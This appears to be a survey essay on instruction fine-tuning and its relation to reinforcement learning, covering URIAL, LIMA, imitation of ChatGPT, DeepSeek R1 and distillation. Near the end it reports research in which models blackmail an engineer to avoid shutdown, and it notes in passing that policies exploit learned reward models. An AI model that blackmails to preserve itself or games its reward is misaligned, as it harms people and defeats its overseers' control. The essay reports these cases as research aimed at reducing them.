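In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions token by token. They had a fine-tuned model write a response, then checked how the pretrained model ranked each token in it. Across 1,000 prompts, 77.7% of the tokens were the pretrained model's first choice and 92.2% were among its top three. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Thank" and "sorry", and came mostly near the start of a response.

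These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. At every position, the pretrained model saw the response that the fine-tuned model had written so far, so it never had to plan a response itself. A single token can also decide whether an answer is right. In an arithmetic problem from Chen and colleagues, the fine-tuned model gave the correct total of $694, while a lightly modified pretrained model worked out the same three costs but added them up to $894.

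Lin and colleagues then built a prompt, URIAL, from a set of rules and three example answers in the style of ChatGPT. On their own test set, pretrained models with this prompt matched or beat some fine-tuned models. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on more models with MT-Bench, which scores two-turn conversations out of 10. Llama 2 70B scored 7.11 with URIAL and 7.20 in its official fine-tuned version. The gap was much wider for stronger pretrained models. Llama 3 70B scored 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 in its fine-tuned version, and GPT-4 scored 6.50 and 8.99.

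Developers had trained those official versions on far more than three examples, often with RLHF as well, so Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and SFT on the same data. With a small number of good examples, the two scored almost the same on the first turn, but SFT did clearly better on the second. They also found that sampling settings explain part of URIAL's success. With URIAL's settings, one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 6.61 on the first turn with no examples and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt.

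#### Changing few parameters

Chen and colleagues took a pretrained model and changed only its last layer, which turns the model's internal representation of the text into probabilities for the next token. They trained this layer to match the probabilities of the fully fine-tuned model, and called whatever it could learn this way "superficial knowledge".

With Llama 2, the new layer recovered all of the fine-tuned model's gains on safety and toxicity tests, and an average of 78% of the gains on truthfulness and 58% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 3.7% to 14.0%, compared with 23.0% for the fully fine-tuned version. Much of the gain came from writing out the work in steps. By this measure, refusing harmful requests is superficial, while arithmetic is only partly superficial.

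The measure equates "superficial" with "learnable in the last layer", but Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to do so. LoRA, a common method that adds small sets of trainable weights throughout the model, less than 1% of the total, often works well. On GSM8K, training only the last layer gave neither short programs nor high accuracy, by the measure described next.

#### Measuring adaptation in bits

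Vergara-Browne and colleagues put prompts, training examples and added weights on one scale by treating each as a computer program that adapts the pretrained model to a task. The complexity of a task $T$ at a performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

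A program that fine-tunes on 100 examples has to contain those examples in compressed form, and one that uses LoRA has to contain the added weights. The pretrained model and standard software libraries don't count toward the program's length. The hypothesis is then that a short program can reach high performance with the model on many tasks that are complex without it.

The programs they found were very short. One of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without help, none of the pretrained models they tested had scored above 29.6%. A program of about 151 kilobytes reached 78.4%. Prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, fine-tuning on a subset of examples at medium lengths, and added weights at the longest. The lengths of these programs are upper limits on the true minimum, which nobody can compute.

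Reaching a model's best score can take a much longer program. For the pretrained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, GSM8K accuracy kept rising until programs reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems.

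This definition makes the hypothesis testable at any chosen length and score, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a cutoff for either. As a result, the hypothesis can be true for a given model and task if 70% accuracy is enough, but false if 95% is required.

### Tasks that keep improving with more data

The best evidence against the claim that a few examples are enough comes from tasks with checkable answers. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples for mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that require several steps of reasoning. Performance $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

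$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

If $b$ were 4, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by $10^{1/4}$, or about 1.8, taking it from 20% to 36%. Accuracy can't pass 100%, so the curve has to flatten eventually, but on most of these tasks it was still rising after thousands of examples.

When they sorted the wrong answers by type, formatting errors had mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. They also fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems and the GSM8K version solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA version 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version 0.24% of the time. A preference test like LIMA's can therefore miss improvements that more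 data brings.

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that models acquire some of their reasoning ability after pretraining, but their results also fit the weaker interpretation that the examples make existing ability easier to use. The 545-byte program for Olmo 3 supports the weaker interpretation, since 545 bytes is hardly enough information to teach a model arithmetic.

LIMO (Ye and colleagues, 2025) applied LIMA's approach to competition mathematics. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 817 worked solutions, and it solved 57% of the problems in AIME 2024, a difficult contest for high school students. Alibaba had already trained that model on a great deal of mathematics and tuned it to follow instructions, so the 817 examples built on skills it already had. Large general-purpose collections have still kept growing. For Tülu 3 (2024), the Allen Institute for AI assembled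 939,344 examples, and its models kept improving on average as they were trained on more of the examples, most clearly on the math benchmark GSM8K.

A thousand good examples can be enough to teach a strong pretrained model to answer ordinary questions in a consistent and well-organized way. The model also needs some example conversations to learn to converse, and more than LIMA's 13 refusal examples to learn to refuse reliably. The number needed for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning depends mostly on how much the model learned in pretraining and how high a score the developer wants.

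### Volunteers, employees and annotators

Developers outside the large companies had few human-written demonstrations to work with at first. Many used ChatGPT's answers, which created a legal problem. Databricks, a data company, trained its first Dolly model on the Alpaca data, and SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that customers could not use it commercially because OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to build competitors. Databricks responded by holding a contest in which its roughly 5,000 employees wrote new data. Three human-written datasets became widely known:

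| | Dolly 15k | OpenAssistant Conversations | No Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Databricks employees | More than 13,500 volunteers | Skilled paid annotators |
| Size | About 15,000 examples | 161,443 messages in 35 languages | 10,000 examples |
| License | Creative Commons, commercial use allowed | Apache 2.0, commercial use allowed | Creative Commons, noncommercial only |

Dolly's writers worked on task categories from the InstructGPT paper, such as brainstorming and summarization. In Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), chief executive Ali Ghodsi called the work "a reverse Jeopardy" meant to show the model how to behave. Willison, in *Free Dolly*, describes the license as Attribution-ShareAlike, which requires anyone who adapts the data to share the result on the same terms. Databricks fine-tuned the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia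 on the data and said the result was "not a state-of-the-art model" but followed instructions surprisingly well. According to Search Engine Journal, the company meant it as a starting point for others.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where volunteers wrote prompts and replies, rated one another's messages, ranked competing replies and flagged spam. Moderators reviewed flagged messages and used a "Trollboard" that listed the users with the most complaints. About 69,600 of the dataset's messages are assistant replies, and a small share of all messages is machine-written. The volunteers were not representative of the public, since 89.1% identified as male and their median age was 26.

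Models trained on this data did better on preference tests than on tests of ability. Falcon 40B, fine-tuned on the top-ranked conversations, got a higher rating than ChatGPT in pairwise comparisons (1192 against 1110), but scored 9% on a coding test where ChatGPT scored 72%. Reinforcement learning also helped less consistently than it had for InstructGPT. Kilcher and colleagues suspect this was partly because their reward model learned from rankings of human-written replies, whereas OpenAI's labelers had ranked responses from its SFT models.

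Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes the dataset as one "that wasn't generated by GPTs" and sets aside 9,500 of its examples for training. The training data for Tülu 3 included all 9,500, along with 7,132 examples from OpenAssistant and 100,000 from Aya, a later multilingual collection by volunteers. Open developers were thus still using human-written answers in late 2024, but in much larger mixtures where other models had written many of the responses.

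### Learning from a stronger model

Answers from a stronger model are cheap and often better than what a hired writer would produce in the same time. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much a weaker model gains from training on them. They collected ChatGPT's responses from a research dataset, two Discord servers and conversations that users had shared online. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, ranging from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of this data.

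Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The model had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT wrote a list, LLaMA also wrote one 13% of the time before fine-tuning and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second response from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge had trouble noticing that many of these confident answers were wrong.

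Benchmarks showed almost no progress. On Natural Questions, which tests factual knowledge, the general imitation data made the models worse, while 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples of the same kind of question made them better:

| Accuracy on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17 | 20 |
| General imitation data | 10 | 15 |
| Imitation data for this task | 22 | 27 |

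ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed more than half of the gap for the larger model. Using a larger pretrained model also helped much more than adding imitation data. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better pretrained models instead of copying ChatGPT. They added that training a model on answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess, the problem Schulman had described.

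DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, contains strong evidence that imitation can transfer ability. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model then solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. A pretrained Qwen model of the same size solved 47% after DeepSeek applied large-scale reinforcement learning directly to it.

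The two studies' findings conflict less than their conclusions. DeepSeek's examples concentrated on problems like those in the test, and its pretrained models were much stronger than the first LLaMA. Gudibande and colleagues also saw gains under these two conditions. R1's responses also include the steps leading to an answer, so a smaller model can learn a method from them and apply it to new problems. A model can learn little from a short factual answer by ChatGPT beyond the fact and ChatGPT's phrasing.

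## Pipelines that shorten, replace or skip the demonstration stage

Before building R1, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without any demonstrations, applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base. Guo, Yang and colleagues, who describe the work in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025, later published in *Nature*), suspected that SFT would limit the model because the solutions people write often leave out the checking and reconsidering that hard problems require.

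### Reinforcement learning from the pretrained model

Guo and colleagues trained R1-Zero with verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking the model's answer. The program compared final answers to math problems with known solutions and ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned a second reward, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers, as a short fixed prompt required. They avoided learned reward models here because a policy tends to learn to exploit them in long training runs.

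The policy wrote 16 responses to each problem, and an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compared them with one another. If response $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If one of 16 responses is correct and receives a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the correct response has an advantage of 3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26. PPO typically needs an additional model, about as large as the policy, to estimate the reward a partly written response will receive, but GRPO does not.

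The share of AIME 2024 problems that the model solved in a single try rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking the most common of several sampled answers raised this to 86.7%, well above the average contestant's score. The responses also grew much longer, and the model began to recheck its work and try other approaches partway through.

However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The model was also weak at tasks outside its training. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as length limits, R1-Zero followed all the instructions in only 46.6% of prompts.

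### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 went through two rounds of SFT, each followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows its scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers R1's responses to those of a reference model.

| Stage | Data | Who or what wrote the responses | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold-start SFT | Thousands of examples | R1-Zero, with rewriting by people and DeepSeek-V3 | 59.0% | 50.1% |
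| First reinforcement learning | About 80,000 reasoning prompts | The policy | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Second SFT | 804,745 examples | Mostly the model from the previous stage | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Final reinforcement learning | Reasoning prompts and about 66,000 general ones | The policy | 79.8% | 87.6% |

A cold start is a small SFT stage that prepares a model for reinforcement learning. For its cold start, DeepSeek sampled several R1-Zero solutions per problem and kept the correct, readable ones. Human annotators rewrote some in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek did this mainly to improve the product, since users seem to prefer reasoning written in the first person. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

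In the first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This slightly lowered performance but made the reasoning easier to read.

The second SFT stage was far larger. About 600,000 of its examples came from rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to a prompt and the developer keeps only the correct ones. The developer used DeepSeek-V3, its earlier chat model, to check some answers against a known solution. The other roughly 200,000 examples covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, and many came from DeepSeek-V3's SFT data. The examples average 5,355 tokens, so the whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, roughly 7,000 times as much text as InstructGPT's labelers wrote.

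The final stage combined verifiable rewards with reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses, with DeepSeek-V3 instead of human labelers comparing the responses in each pair. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on them led the policy to exploit the reward model.

R1 was the better product, but R1-Zero beat it on some tests. R1-Zero solved 88.1% of the problems in a 2024 Chinese mathematics contest, compared with R1's 78.8%, and scored 75.8% to R1's 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. These results fit the suspicion that demonstrations can hold a model back, but they are weak evidence because R1 also trained on other kinds of tasks and had the language reward.

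### When a model can skip SFT

Reinforcement learning needs the pretrained model to succeed sometimes. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a batch of 16 samples includes at least one correct answer is $1-(1-p)^{16}$. This is about 1.6%, or one batch in 63, for a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries, and about 81% for one that succeeds once in ten. When all 16 answers are wrong, they earn the same accuracy reward, so the model learns nothing from them about how to solve the problem.

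Guo and colleagues ran into this kind of limit in their first attempts, with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models did not improve meaningfully on AIME and began to repeat themselves as their responses got longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. But what a model learned beforehand seems to matter at least as much as its size. Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model specialized in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 through reinforcement learning, compared with 7.9% for its official instruction-tuned version.

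R1-Zero skipped the demonstration stage, but it also benefited from pretraining on a lot of text that resembled demonstrations. Its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including worked reasoning. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add machine-written text, but some of the web pages it collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models.

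The other condition is a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it couldn't easily determine whether they were correct. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no correct answer to compare with. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek used human-annotated supervised data and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues concluded that their pipeline needed both supervised training and reinforcement learning.

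Even where answers can be checked, SFT can greatly reduce the amount of reinforcement learning needed. If demonstrations raise a model's success rate on a type of problem from one in 1,000 to one in ten, most batches will contain successes to reinforce. Demonstrations also teach format quickly. R1 already scored 71.7% on IF-Eval after its cold-start fine-tuning. Developers can also use demonstrations to change a pretrained model's habits before reinforcement learning strengthens those habits, as it did with copying in Ziegler and colleagues' summarizer.

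### How SFT affects later reinforcement learning

The choice of demonstrations can limit what reinforcement learning achieves later. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and an artificial arithmetic task. The numbers 0 to 10 had arbitrary new names, and all sums and products wrapped around at 11, so the model could not rely much on arithmetic it already knew. It had to either apply a series of operations to a starting number (evaluation problems) or work back from the result to the starting number (inversion problems).

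A solution could work forward through the operations or backward from the last one. Either method can solve both types of problem, but forward reasoning is much easier for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. The researchers made three SFT datasets of 2,048 examples, one with forward solutions, one with backward solutions and one with a random mix. Their problems had two to five operations, and the three models trained on them each solved about 80% of new problems of that length. Reinforcement learning then used 1,024 prompts, which in the main experiment had six to nine operations.

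| Accuracy on problems with 6–9 operations | Forward only | Backward only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 57.0% | 24.5% | 47.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on short problems | 48.0% | 18.4% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on long problems | 58.3% | 50.8% | 95.7% |

The forward-only model had the best score on long problems after SFT, but it hardly improved during reinforcement learning. The mixed model started lower and came close to a perfect score because it learned which method suited which problem. At first it used each method about half the time, so about 99% of its groups of eight responses to a problem would have included both, and training could reinforce whichever one worked. This couldn't happen with the forward-only model because it had no backward solutions.

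Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a similar result for problems that chain several smaller ones together. Reinforcement learning improved the model on problems with three to five parts only if the SFT data included two-part problems; being able to solve the parts separately was not enough. They note that this conflicts with another study, in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine skills. Their results come from one small model and an artificial task. A large model's pretraining data already includes many ways to solve ordinary problems, so its SFT data may restrict it less.

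In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) studied how the SFT loss affects later training. They started from DFT, which weights each token by the probability that the model being trained gives it. Tokens that the model already favors therefore get more weight, become more probable and then get still more weight. PriFT breaks this feedback loop by taking the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model from before SFT. One version, PriFT-prob, uses these probabilities directly as weights. The other, PriFT-mass, trains only on tokens that rank high enough in the frozen model's predictions and weights them equally.

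The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 100,000 worked math solutions with each method, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all four models. They sampled 16 answers per problem on five math tests and measured average accuracy and the share of problems with at least one correct answer:

| | Average accuracy, before → after | At least one correct in 16, before → after |
|---|---|---|
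| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% → 42.7% | 55.0% → 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% → 39.6% | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7% → 46.2% | 63.8% → 70.2% |
| PriFT-mass | 39.2% → 47.7% | 65.6% → 67.6% |

DFT led ordinary SFT by 13 points before reinforcement learning and trailed it by 3 points afterward. In the same experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter math model, DFT's lead shrank from about 14 points to 3. A better score after SFT therefore doesn't reliably predict a better final model.

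Wang and colleagues attribute DFT's small gains to a lack of variety. In a related 7-billion-parameter model, DFT made many next-token choices almost certain, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to try. This explanation is reasonable for DFT, but the share of problems solved at least once did not predict the gains either. Ordinary SFT had the lowest share before reinforcement learning and improved the most. The experiment also does not show whether SFT helped at all, because the researchers did not compare a run that started reinforcement learning from the base model. Before any fine-tuning, that model, Qwen3-8B-Base, had an average accuracy of 29.9%, higher than after ordinary SFT.

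### Developers' pipelines in 2026

Two technical reports from 2026 show developers keeping supervised training but drawing much of its data from models. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, on a mixture of public instruction data and its own. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), the company's own data combined prompts written by people with synthetic instructions from stronger models. Much of the coding data consisted of recorded sessions in which an agent edited files, ran tools and tested the results. Each session demonstrates the whole process of working on a task, whereas InstructGPT's labelers usually wrote a sentence or two.

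A short reinforcement learning stage followed, using verifiable rewards where possible and a learned reward model elsewhere. Sirovatka and colleagues call the result a preliminary release because they had used most of their computing time for pretraining.

DeepSeek also kept fine-tuning for its V4 models, the largest of which has 1.6 trillion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate models for areas such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning with GRPO. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek replaced the kind of reward model InstructGPT used with one that judges responses against written criteria. The policy itself serves as this reward model and is trained to judge better, which reduces the need for human annotation. Neither company gives the number of examples in its description of fine-tuning.

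DeepSeek then combined more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. In ordinary distillation, as with the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's responses, a student imitates text that a teacher has written. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. With $\pi_\theta$ for the student, $\pi_{E_i}$ for specialist $i$ and $w_i$ for that specialist's weight, the loss is

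$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPD}}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}).$$

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at some position. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If the student's probabilities change to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to about 0.04.

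Like DAgger, this method trains the student in situations it reaches itself, including those that follow its own mistakes. It also gives feedback on every token, while a verifiable reward usually gives one score for a whole response. DeepSeek compared probabilities across the full vocabulary because an estimate based only on the tokens the student had written, though it took less compute, was noisy and often made training unstable.

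In V4, on-policy distillation replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks, but each specialist was still fine-tuned on examples first. Distillation requires a teacher that is already good at the task. Because the student learns to match the teacher's behavior, developers still need another method to produce the best teacher.

### Demonstrations that change behavior in new situations

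Anthropic also still uses SFT to train its Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied which examples improve a model's behavior in situations unlike those in the examples. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could pursue its goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22% of cases, averaged over three kinds of dilemma.

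The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When they used responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

A dataset called "difficult advice" produced the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, so the examples never show an AI resisting temptation itself. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, confirms that this experiment used supervised learning. The model trained on this dataset also did best on a broader automated test of misaligned behavior, where training on dilemmas like those in the evaluation had not helped.

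Models wrote these demonstrations too. Claude drafted the user's question and a response, then rewrote the response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Without the rewrite, the rate of unethical behavior was 19%, close to where it started, so changing the subject to advice did little unless the responses were also good. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that showing the desired behavior is often not enough and that examples should also teach the reasons for it.

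In another experiment, they trained a pretrained model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, then gave it a small amount of ordinary chat SFT. This reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. They also added descriptions of unused tools and more varied instructions to reinforcement learning tasks, which gave a small but significant improvement. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training on documents before fine-tuning can also change what a model learns from demonstrations. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values when they had first been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave.

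Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether the benefits lasted through reinforcement learning. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model using different documents and SFT data, then trained all four on tasks meant to make them less harmful. The versions that behaved better at the start continued to do so throughout training, whereas DFT lost its advantage in Wang and colleagues' experiment with the larger model.
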